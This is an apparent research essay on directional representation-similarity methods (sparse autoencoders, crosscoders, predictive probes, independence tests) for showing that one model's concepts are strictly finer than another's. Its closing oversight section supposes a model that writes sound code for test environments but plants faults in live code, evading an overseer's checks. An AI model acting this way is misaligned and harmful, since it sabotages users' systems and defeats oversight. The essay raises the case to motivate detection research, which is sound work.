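A nearest-neighbour score, like an R² or a stitching penalty, sums up a whole representation in one number, so it cannot show which concept one model lacks. For example, an R² of 0.99 from network B to network A doesn't reveal whether B fails to separate beagles from poodles or safe requests from dangerous ones. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) likewise criticise CCA, CKA and RSA for giving no insight into what makes two networks similar or different.

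Scoring each direction separately helps only partly, since a direction may mix several concepts. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are easier to interpret, so one could train an SAE dictionary on each model and compare their features. If several of model A's features correspond to one of model B's, or some have no counterpart in B, A's concepts may be finer, but both patterns also appear between two dictionaries trained on the same model.

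### When one feature splits into several

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied how features change as a dictionary grows. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest, while the average number of active entries rose only from 35 to 44.

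Some of the improvement came from feature splitting, in which several narrow entries replace a broad one. To find out whether larger dictionaries only split old features or also add new ones, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching:

1. For each entry in the larger dictionary, find the most similar direction in the smaller one. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
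2. If the highest similarity is below 0.7, call the entry novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
3. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction entry and swap it for the entries it resembles, along with any other entries that resemble them.

Unlike model stitching, this needs no trained map, because both dictionaries describe the same activations. The threshold of 0.7 comes from experiment. Adding an entry below it usually reduced the smaller dictionary's error, while adding one above it usually increased the error, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. For Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, the best threshold was 0.4.

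Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding these entries to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar directions in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the phrase occurred, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

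Both dictionaries describe the same activations from GPT-2 Small. Splitting within one model therefore shows only that the dictionary has become more detailed. A researcher who thought the dictionaries came from two models might mistakenly conclude that the second model had finer concepts and represented a phrase that the first did not.

### Larger dictionaries also combine concepts

A more specific entry may not be a refinement. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active entries, so it favours the second dictionary. The "blue square" entry adds no information beyond the colour and the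 shape, although it looks like a finer concept than either.

To test whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

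The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may carry information that its parts lack. Still, many of the parts closely resembled entries in a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

### How much splitting depends on the method

The amount of splitting also varies with the method of decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compared two methods on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One used per-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The other was parameter decomposition, which writes the network's weights as a sum of simple pieces. With transcoders, 57.0% of the pieces in a small decomposition had more than one match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in a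 decomposition eight times larger, compared with 2.7% for parameter decomposition.

Parameter decomposition discourages splitting because the network's output must stay roughly the same when the method switches off any combination of the pieces that are unnecessary for a given input. If the method split one mechanism into many specialised pieces, the unnecessary ones would often stay on, and their combined contributions would distort the output.

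The 2.7% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because a piece with no match counts the same as a piece with exactly one. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated parameter decomposition with a different random seed, the average best match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Many pieces may therefore have had no match. The number of pieces in use is better evidence. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the available number grew eightfold, whereas with transcoders it grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

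Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting in SAEs is often temporary. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few of a large stock of atomic features, and prove that under certain conditions SAEs recover the most common ones first. A dictionary with m entries recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that activate the atom, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee covers rarer atoms.

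They explain splitting with three example atoms, for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for one entry learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms, and the general feature returns.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern in an SAE trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns texts into vectors. With a dictionary of 512 entries, the feature for the initial letter "a" activated for 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". With 2,048 entries, it activated for only 24%, because a separate "ab" feature activated for most of them instead. With 131,072 entries, it activated for 95% again. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries per text as the largest one, so an overly tight limit on active entries may be the main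 cause of splitting.

About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 also had matches in every larger dictionary. This supports comparing models by their features, because a feature that persists across dictionary sizes is more likely to belong to the model. However, the evidence covers only common features, and the distinction that makes one model's concepts finer may be rare.

### Matching the dictionaries of two models

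Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, compared dictionaries from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Directions in different models are not comparable, so Son and colleagues matched features by how strongly their activations correlated over the same text. They matched features one-to-one and also many-to-one, where several features of one model could share a partner in the other. They used many-to-one matching to probe whether the smaller layer's dictionary could be embedded in the larger one.

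After matching, they compared the paired features with SVCCA. The highest score was 0.73 for one-to-one matching and 0.69 for many-to-one, both between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Random pairs scored at most about 0.03. The two models clearly have a lot in common, but the experiment could not have shown that one contained the other. Many-to-one matching pairs every feature with its closest match, even if that match is poor, so it can't identify features that have no counterpart. SVCCA is also symmetric, so its score can't show which model contains the other.

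Requiring a minimum correlation would allow features to go unmatched, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold. Peng and colleagues matched features between two dictionaries of 131,072 entries each, one from Gemini Embedding 2 and one from an Nvidia embedding model. At a threshold of 0.7, about 11,000 features matched, leaving 92% of each dictionary without a counterpart. At 0.5, about 27,000 matched, leaving 79% without one.

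Such a threshold can hide containment, as the earlier representations F, with one unit for each of four breeds, and C, with one for dogs and one for cats, show. Suppose each unit is a dictionary entry. Each breed feature then has a correlation of 0.577 with the feature for its species. With a threshold of 0.7, no feature in either model has a counterpart, so F and C look completely different, while with a threshold of 0.5, every feature has one. Neither result shows that F is strictly finer, because C's "dog" feature corresponds to the sum of two features in F rather than to a single feature.

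### Crosscoders

Instead of training two dictionaries and matching them afterwards, one can train a single dictionary on both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this method, the crosscoder, in 2024. For each input, a crosscoder reads both models' activations and computes one list of feature strengths, z. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that list with a separate set of directions:

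h_A ≈ D_A z and h_B ≈ D_B z

Feature i therefore has one direction in A, dᵢᴬ, and another in B, dᵢᴮ. Their lengths show how much the feature contributes to each model. The relative decoder norm compares them:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 suggests that the feature is exclusive to A, a value near 0 suggests that it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both models share it.

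Training favours shared features because the crosscoder can activate only a limited number of features, and a shared one reduces the reconstruction error in both models rather than just one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, saw this effect when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two language models from different companies. For each model, they picked the 500 features whose relative norms most strongly favoured it. The 500 features for Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so even these had directions in Qwen about an eighth as long as those in Llama.

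Counts of exclusive features also depend on the threshold researchers choose for exclusivity. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small dense language model and a small mixture of experts from scratch on the same data. A mixture of experts sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Their crosscoder found 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts, and 18,940 shared ones. This difference does not show that the dense model has finer concepts, because their formula counts a feature as exclusive to the dense model if its direction in the other model is less than 60% as long. Such a feature can still contribute substantially to both models. The lengths also depend on the scale of each model's activations.

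In an earlier attempt with a standard crosscoder, many features counted as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share, but separately trained networks have unrelated axes, so even a concept that both represent would be expected to have a similarity near zero. To correct the supposed overestimate, they designated some features as shared and forced each of these to have the same direction in both models. This constraint makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but is arbitrary for models trained separately.

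Crosscoders have a more basic problem with refinement, because they can label a finer concept as shared. Suppose a crosscoder trained on F and C has one feature per breed. The spaniel feature has the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) in F and (1, 0) in C, and the terrier feature has (0, 1, 0, 0) in F and the same (1, 0) in C. If each photograph activates one feature, the crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations perfectly. All four features have a relative norm of 0.5 and so count as shared, although C does not separate spaniels from terriers.

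A more accurate description would have shared features for dogs and cats and exclusive features for the breeds, but it would need two active features per photograph, so training favours the misleading version. The asymmetry is still visible in the directions, because spaniel and terrier have the same direction in C and different ones in F. Researchers can therefore look for finer concepts by checking for pairs of shared features that have the same direction in one model but different directions in the other.

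### Dedicated feature crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder to counter the bias towards shared features. It divides the dictionary in advance into a set for A only, a set for B only and a shared set. A's activations must be rebuilt from the first and third sets, and B's from the second and third. Training minimises

‖h_A − D_A z_(A,shared)‖² + ‖h_B − D_B z_(B,shared)‖² + αL_aux

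where z_(A,shared) contains the strengths of the A-only and shared features, z_(B,shared) is the equivalent for B, and L_aux is a small extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. An A-only feature has a direction of length zero in B, so B's reconstruction error puts no pressure on it to become shared.

The design was tested on artificial data with a known answer. Each of 2,048 concepts was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Of these, 1,946 were present in both artificial models, 51 only in the first and 51 only in the second. The second model's directions went through a random affine map to imitate a different architecture. A feature counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

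The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably normal for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features.

This usually came with a higher rate of false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly placed in an exclusive set, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because missing a dangerous feature in a safety audit is worse than flagging a harmless one. False positives are a bigger problem for a claim of strict refinement, which requires that B has no exclusive features, because a single false positive on B's side seems to refute it.

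The fixed size of the exclusive sets makes this worse. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the dictionary had 131,072 entries, and each model received 5% of them, or about 6,550, for its exclusive features. Qwen would have had the same number of entries for training to fill even if Llama had contained everything in Qwen, so the number of features in each set isn't evidence of which model is finer.

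The artificial data did not test for refinement either. No concept was a subdivision of another, and each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked, which makes the models incomparable. A dedicated crosscoder can also still reach the misleading solution for F and C by putting all four breeds in the shared set. The design is therefore better suited to finding concepts the other model lacks than to finding finer versions of shared ones.

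### Testing exclusive features in Llama and Qwen

Real models have no answer key, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that does not rely on the crosscoder. It has four steps:

1. Train an affine map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to translate the feature's direction into the other model.
3. Add the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's while each generates text. Researchers call this steering.
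4. Have a language model rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means steering had quite different effects in the two models. Features from the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive sets mostly scored near 5, whereas those from the standard crosscoder clustered at both ends of the scale. The two designs had almost identical scores for shared features and explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.817.

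The exclusive features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering Qwen towards the party feature made it repeat party narratives, and steering it away made it answer more candidly about Tiananmen Square. Steering with the same feature had almost no effect on Llama. In a comparison of two other models, the method found a feature the researchers had not anticipated, which controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But most exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

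Llama may still be able to distinguish party narratives from other text. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that "exclusive" describes a representation, not what a model can conceive of. In their account, Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama could represent the same distinction non-linearly, or represent it linearly but respond to it differently, and either would raise the score.

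The translation step can also raise the score artificially. A direction is the difference between two activation vectors, so the constant that an affine map adds should cancel out, but the published formula adds it to every translated direction. Unless the constant is small, it pushes the second model the same way for every feature, which could make a shared feature look exclusive.

### Predicting each concept from the other model

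Kondapaneni and colleagues avoid looking for a matching feature. They predict each of one model's concepts from all of the other model's activations. Their method, RSVC, compares image networks one object class at a time:

1. Cut the images that either network assigns to the class into patches, and record both networks' activations.
2. Factorise each network's activations into ten concepts, giving the strength of every concept in every patch.
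3. Train a sparse linear map from the second network's activations to the first network's concept strengths, and another in the opposite direction.
4. On held-out patches, correlate the predicted and actual strengths of each concept.

In one illustration, two networks both represent a "sky background" concept well, but the second represents the first's "blue jay tail" concept poorly. The method also predicts each concept from the activations of the network it came from. This gives a ceiling for the comparison, since a concept that can't be predicted from its own network's activations is little use for judging the other network.

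This approach gives the right answer for F and C. F's activations predict C's "dog" concept with a correlation of 1, because the map can add the spaniel and terrier units. C's activations predict F's "spaniel" concept with a correlation of only 0.577. The comparison is therefore asymmetric, like R², and it also identifies the concepts that C lacks.

To test whether a poorly predicted concept matters to the first network, Kondapaneni and colleagues replace the concept's real strengths with the other network's predictions, rebuild the activations and pass them to the first network's classifier. They repeat this with the first network's own predictions and compare the results. Across four pairs of networks, two with a clear gap in accuracy and two without, they attribute some of the differences between models to concepts that one represents well and the other does not.

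They also warn against comparing concepts only by the images that activate them most. The regression penalises errors on the largest values heavily, so the real and predicted concepts can have the same top images but differ on the rest. They therefore show the patches where the prediction is much too high or too low, which reveal what the second network confuses with the concept.

The method still depends on which concepts the factorisation finds. With ten concepts per class, it may miss a rare distinction in both networks. A sparse linear map can also miss a concept that the other network encodes non-linearly.

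### Translation without matching

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. Translation means that one model's features can be used to rebuild the other's activations. Concept consistency is stricter and requires each numbered feature to have the same strength in both models for every input.

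They prove that the two properties are equivalent if each dictionary reconstructs its own model's activations perfectly and no two lists of feature strengths produce the same activations. Real dictionaries break the second condition because they have more entries than the layer has dimensions. To see how much this matters, they trained coupled SAEs on three image models. Each model has its own SAE, and extra terms in the loss align the SAEs with each other. Both scores below range from roughly 0 to 1, and higher is better.

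| Training | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Coupled for translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Coupled for consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Coupled for both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Coupled for both, 1 in 100 images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Crosscoder reading both models | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder reading one model | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Training for one property did little to improve the other. The SAEs in the fifth row were trained on matching activations for only 1% of the images and otherwise learned to match the overall distributions.

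If F and C had identical feature strengths for every photograph, and both dictionaries rebuilt their models perfectly, each model's activations would determine the other's, so neither could be strictly finer. Perfect consistency is therefore evidence that the models are equivalent. When F is strictly finer than C, its activations can be translated perfectly into C's even though the two models' features are not perfectly consistent, because F's separate features for spaniels and terriers must both produce C's activations for a dog. A failed one-to-one match therefore doesn't show that F lacks C's concepts.

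The last two rows of the table concern breeds that a crosscoder labels as shared. A crosscoder normally takes activations from both models as input, so F can supply the breed even when the crosscoder is reconstructing C. With activations from C alone, it lacks the information to determine which breed feature to activate. Computing each shared feature from one model at a time could therefore expose the refinement. But the consistency score fell to zero for image models with a lot in common, probably because training doesn't require a crosscoder to work with one model's activations alone. Such a failure could therefore come from the crosscoder as easily as from the model.

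Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on shared structure and does not explicitly model features found in only one model. Their scores measure how well two sets of concepts align but do not identify the concepts that have no match.

### No counterpart found, or none exists

All these methods search for a counterpart among a limited set of candidates. Matching is limited to single entries in a dictionary, a crosscoder to the features that one training run produced, and RSVC and the exclusivity score to linear maps. Finding a counterpart is good evidence that the other model has the concept, at least if the match holds on new inputs. Failing to find one may mean that the concept is missing, or that the dictionary was too small, the threshold too high or the map too simple.

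Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on the same two models, varying the size of the exclusive sets and the random seed. All five found the feature for party alignment and four found the one for American exceptionalism, but only two or three found the narrower features for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. The standard crosscoder found only the broad party feature. Because the models were the same each time, these differences show that a search can easily miss features that are present. The narrower features were found least reliably, and they matter most for deciding whether one model's concepts are finer than the other's.

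Comparing a model with itself gives a rough baseline for how many features go unmatched. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the entries had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but the other 6% had no such counterpart, even though both dictionaries described the same activations. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that the overlap is often below half for other SAEs. With overlap that low, finding that 10% of one model's features are exclusive to it would be very little evidence that the models differ.

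## Testing a claim that one model is strictly finer

A failed search for a concept is weak evidence that the concept is missing, yet a claim of strict refinement depends on something being missing. The claim that A is strictly finer than B combines two claims:

- Containment: for every concept in B, some predictor recovers it from A within a stated tolerance.
- Absence: for at least one concept in A, no predictor recovers it from B.

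The claim that model A is strictly finer than model B has two parts, containment and absence. Containment means that every concept in B can be predicted from A. A researcher can support it by training one working predictor for each concept and testing it on held-out inputs. Absence means that at least one concept in A can't be predicted from B by any predictor, and a researcher can try only some of the possible predictors. If a linear map and three neural networks all fail to tell beagles from poodles using B, this supports absence only relative to those four predictors and the data used to train them. A better predictor could later overturn the result.

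A researcher can get some evidence that B lacks a distinction A makes, without training a predictor, by looking for near-collisions in B. Suppose the activations for a photograph of a beagle and a photograph of a poodle are 0.01 apart in B, while A separates the two clearly. A predictor that reads B's activations and outputs 1 for beagles and −1 for poodles would have to change its output by 2 over that distance. The pair therefore rules out every predictor, however large, whose output changes by less than 200 per unit of distance. One such pair may be an exception, so the researcher would need to find many among ordinary photographs of the two breeds.

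### Absence as conditional dependence

In statistical terms, absence is a failure of conditional independence. Let Y be a label, such as the breed. If B contains everything that A contains about Y, then Y is independent of A given B, meaning that adding A's activations to B's does not improve a prediction of Y. The joint probe of Hewitt and colleagues measures this improvement for a limited observer, as the drop in prediction loss when the probe receives A's activations as well as B's.

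In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that no test for conditional independence works without assumptions about the distribution of the data. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. This is true for any form of dependence and any sample size.

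Testing ordinary independence doesn't have this problem, because shuffling one variable shows what the data would look like without a relationship. The problem also disappears if B takes only a few values, since the researcher can run a separate test within each. But activations are continuous, and nearly every input produces a new value of B, so there is usually only one observation of A and Y for each value, even if Y is a discrete label.

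He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example of how a test can go wrong. B is a single normally distributed unit. A's unit is the digit in B's thirtieth decimal place plus noise, and Y is the same digit plus separate noise. A and Y are clearly correlated, and B looks unrelated to both, so a test would normally conclude that A contains information about Y that B lacks. But B determines the digit, so it already contains all the information A has about Y. This is the injectivity problem again, since the information is in B but no practical predictor would find it.

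Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure as a remedy. The researcher predicts one of A's units from B, predicts Y from B, and tests whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two predictions' mean squared distances from the best possible predictions shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and variables of unit variance, this roughly means that both mean squared distances should be well below 0.01.

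A predictor that is too simple can produce a false positive. Suppose B's unit is x, A's unit is x², and Y is x² plus a little noise. A linear map from x predicts neither A's unit nor Y, so the errors are strongly correlated, and the test wrongly indicates that A has something B lacks. A predictor that can square x removes the correlation. He et al. find that such prediction errors are the root cause of false positives in a broader class of tests, and that choosing settings to make a test more sensitive tends to produce more false positives. How much to trust a small p-value for absence therefore depends on how good the predictors from B are.

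### A test in seven steps

The following procedure is not an established protocol. It combines precautions that researchers have published separately, mostly for other kinds of comparison.

1. Fix the inputs, the layers and the tolerance before computing any scores. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find a combination that gives the desired answer.
2. Predict in both directions, with equal numbers of inputs and source units. One direction alone cannot separate strict refinement from equivalence, and unequal sampling can create a gap by itself.
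3. Climb a ladder of predictive families, from linear maps to large networks. Containment is most convincing if a low rung is enough. For absence, continue until the held-out score stops rising with both the size of the predictor and the amount of training data.
4. Score each concept separately, because an average can hide the one concept that matters. Testing 1,000 concepts at the 5% level would produce about 50 false positives even if B lacked nothing, so the threshold has to allow for the number of tests.
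5. Run the same procedure on two training runs of the same model. These should come out as equivalent, and any differences between them show how large a gap can arise by chance.
6. Correct for width and noise. Wide layers can raise a similarity score by chance, while noisy measurements lower the score that even a perfect predictor could reach.
7. Repeat the test on a shifted set of inputs, because a predictor may rely on a correlation that holds only in the original set.

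The choice of tolerance can decide the outcome. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared vision and language models by the nearest neighbours they share, and gave each shared neighbour the weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are the rescaled distances to that neighbour in the two models, and τ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 1%, the weight is 0.99 for τ = 1, 0.37 for τ = 0.01 and practically zero for τ = 0.0001. With a generous tolerance, more capable models agreed more closely, but this trend flattened as the tolerance shrank.

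The choice of layer needs similar care. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) choose each network's best layer on one set of images and report its score on another, so searching for a layer cannot inflate the reported result.

For individual concepts, a joint probe is safer than subtracting one probe's score from another's. Hewitt and colleagues found that subtraction exaggerated the loss of part-of-speech information in later layers of the language model RoBERTa, as it did with ELMo. The two methods agreed on named entities and sentiment.

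### What a retrained copy and a shuffle can show

A second training run of A, here called A′, serves as a control, as a second animal does in neuroscience. If the procedure finds that A is strictly finer than A′, the concept responsible probably varies from run to run. A′ also tests the predictors. If even the largest predictor cannot recover a concept from A′, its failure to recover that concept from B is little evidence that B lacks it.

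Training independent copies of a language model takes a lot of compute. For *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) could use 25 versions of the small language model BERT that other researchers had pretrained from different random seeds. For SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, they made copies by fine-tuning a single pretrained model. These copies share most of their training, so they probably differ less than two independently trained models would.

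The usual correction for width comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. CKA can be high for unrelated wide layers, but the expected overlap between unrelated sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. Deeper models also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

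To correct for both effects, the researcher shuffles one model's inputs many times and repeats the entire layer search after each shuffle. If s is the real score and c is a high percentile of all the scores, such as the 95th, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. After this correction, the apparent trend for larger models to become more alike mostly disappeared for CKA and other global scores, but it remained for nearest neighbours.

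Shuffling can support a claim of containment but not one of absence. It gives the score expected if A and B were unrelated, but the main doubt about absence is that B may contain the concept in a form the predictors missed. The retrained copy is the more relevant control for that possibility.

The shifted inputs are most informative if the researcher tests the original predictor on them before training a new one. If the original fails but a new one succeeds, A still contains the concept, but the first predictor had learned a relationship specific to the old inputs. If both fail, containment doesn't hold on the new inputs. Klabunde and colleagues take a similar precaution in the ReSi benchmark, where they train some networks on data with artificial shortcuts that reveal the label, then compare the networks on test data where the shortcuts are random.

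### Coarse and fine labels as a known answer

Because this procedure involves so many choices, researchers should first try it on pairs where the answer is known. Artificial pairs are the safest, because containment is certain if a researcher computes B from A by merging the units for two breeds. (The artificial models that Jiralerspong and Bricken built for crosscoders also had a known answer, but each had concepts that the other lacked.) A more realistic test would train two copies of one network on the same photographs, one with breed labels and the other with only "dog" and "cat". The network trained on breeds should be strictly finer, but the other may still make fine distinctions.

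Yang and colleagues found such distinctions in their network trained on five merged labels, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. But the merged classes were unrelated, such as cats and ships. The distinctions were less consistent with the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, as were crabs and lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the bicycles and motorcycles. When Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups instead, the original classes were much better separated. On the five merged labels, the finer structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

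*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that seems to contradict this. In the paper's model, images contain some features common to their broad class and others specific to their subclass. A two-layer network trained on the broad classes learns only the common features well, because they are enough for a low training loss. It then makes many errors on hard images that lack those features, such as a close-up of a cat's fur. A network trained on the subclasses learns both kinds of feature and does well on these images too.

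Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network can keep two clusters apart even when they have the same label. Their clusters have no feature in common, so the network has to learn each one separately, whereas in Hong and colleagues' model a common feature is enough. The CIFAR-100 results fit both theorems. Coarse training seems more likely to lose distinctions between things that look alike, probably including many pairs of dog breeds.

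How much a coarse network appears to have lost also depends on the observer. *Grafit* (2020) reports results for ResNet-50 networks trained on either 127 coarse ImageNet classes or the usual 1,000, and tested on the 1,000 fine classes:

| Training labels | Accuracy with nearest neighbours | Accuracy with a fine-tuned linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 127 coarse classes | 54.7% | 78.1% |
| 1,000 fine classes | 78.0% | 79.3% |

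The gap is 23.3 percentage points with nearest neighbours but 1.2 with the fine-tuned classifier. If fine-tuning also changed the network's weights, the smaller gap would partly reflect new learning, so the second column is weaker evidence about what the coarse network already contained. A training method designed to learn fine distinctions from coarse labels raised the nearest-neighbour figure from 54.7% to 69.1%, so the labels alone don't determine how fine a representation becomes.

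Containment is also uncertain, because the fine network may not include everything in the coarse one. Mehta and Bonner trained networks of the same design on the same images, with either 2 to 64 coarse classes or the usual 1,000. To test whether the coarse networks were reduced versions of the fine one, they kept only the largest principal components of each and compared the results with brain recordings. A reduced version should match the fine network once only a few components remain, but the scores still differed. They conclude that coarse training changes the geometry rather than only discarding dimensions. However, they used RSA for most comparisons, so their results could reflect a change in how strongly the networks represent the same distinctions.

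Most of their coarse labels would also be a poor choice for a test with a known answer, because an image's fine label doesn't determine its coarse one. They made these labels by splitting the images at the median along the principal components of another network, so two photographs of beagles can end up in different coarse classes. In one version, however, they assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to one of eight categories, according to whether the object was natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. The pair of networks from that version would be better for calibration, since the fine labels determine the coarse ones.

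These experiments measured accuracy, clustering or similarity to brains, not how well each network's activations predict the other's. They don't show which directional measures would identify the network trained on fine labels. Before using such a pair of networks, a researcher would have to check with large probes, for each concept, which distinctions the network trained on coarse labels still represents.

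### What benchmarks of similarity measures grade

Existing benchmarks test whether a measure captures how similar two networks are, but none of the three described below tests whether the measure identifies the finer network. The broadest is ReSi, which covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity falls as the networks' accuracies or predictions diverge. Another three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained with different amounts of label noise, shortcuts or data augmentation. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

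No measure did well throughout. CKA, for example, ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. The accuracy test uses the absolute difference in accuracy between two networks, so it doesn't show which is more accurate. Representation topology divergence depends on which network comes first, but Klabunde and colleagues also average its two directions.

ReSi's layer test could be adapted to check whether a measure correctly identifies which of two layers is finer. Klabunde and colleagues measured activations at points that no connection bypasses, so each layer's activations determine the next layer's. An earlier layer is therefore finer than a later one under the exact definition. The answer could differ for a limited observer, because categories are often easier to decode from later layers with a linear probe.

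*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well four measures separate families of vision models, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Its main score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Soft matching of units | 3.59 |
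| Procrustes | 3.03 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 |

Linear prediction came last, although it is the only one of the four measures whose score can differ between directions. Choosing a measure by this ranking would therefore mean rejecting the one best suited to detecting refinement. The low score is expected, because a flexible map ignores many of the coding differences that distinguish one family from another. Ignoring them is an advantage when the aim is to compare which distinctions two networks represent.

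A follow-up, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), adds more measures and human brain scans, and combines the measures into a single network of similarities. Before combining them, it averages the scores in both directions for each pair of models, which removes any difference between the two directions.

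Newer measures have the same limitation. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) extends CKA and distance correlation to several scales or layers at once, using random walks between similar inputs. Some of these versions achieve the best results so far on ReSi's accuracy and output tests for language and vision, but swapping the two networks doesn't change their scores. The multi-layer versions also emphasise structure shared across a network's layers, so a fine distinction present in only a few layers could have less effect on the score.

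A benchmark for direction would need pairs of all four kinds: equivalent, A strictly finer, B strictly finer, and incomparable. It would count how often each measure identified the correct kind. Some of the incomparable pairs should have one representation much larger than the other, because a measure that just favours the larger one would otherwise score well.

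## Why finer concepts matter for oversight

Building such a benchmark would take a lot of work, and the main reason to do it is oversight. The argument has four premises:

1. An overseer judges a model through the overseer's own concepts.
2. If the model's concepts are strictly finer, the model can act on distinctions that the overseer cannot state.
3. Some of those distinctions matter to safety.
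4. A directional measure could reveal the gap before it causes harm.

Suppose an overseer sorts requests only into coding and other work, while the model also separates code for a test environment from code for a live system. The model writes sound code for the test environment and plants a fault in all live code. If half the coding requests are live, the overseer finds faults in half of them and can't predict which. Any rule stated in the overseer's terms treats all coding requests alike, so it can't describe this behaviour. An overseer who checks only test requests finds no faults.

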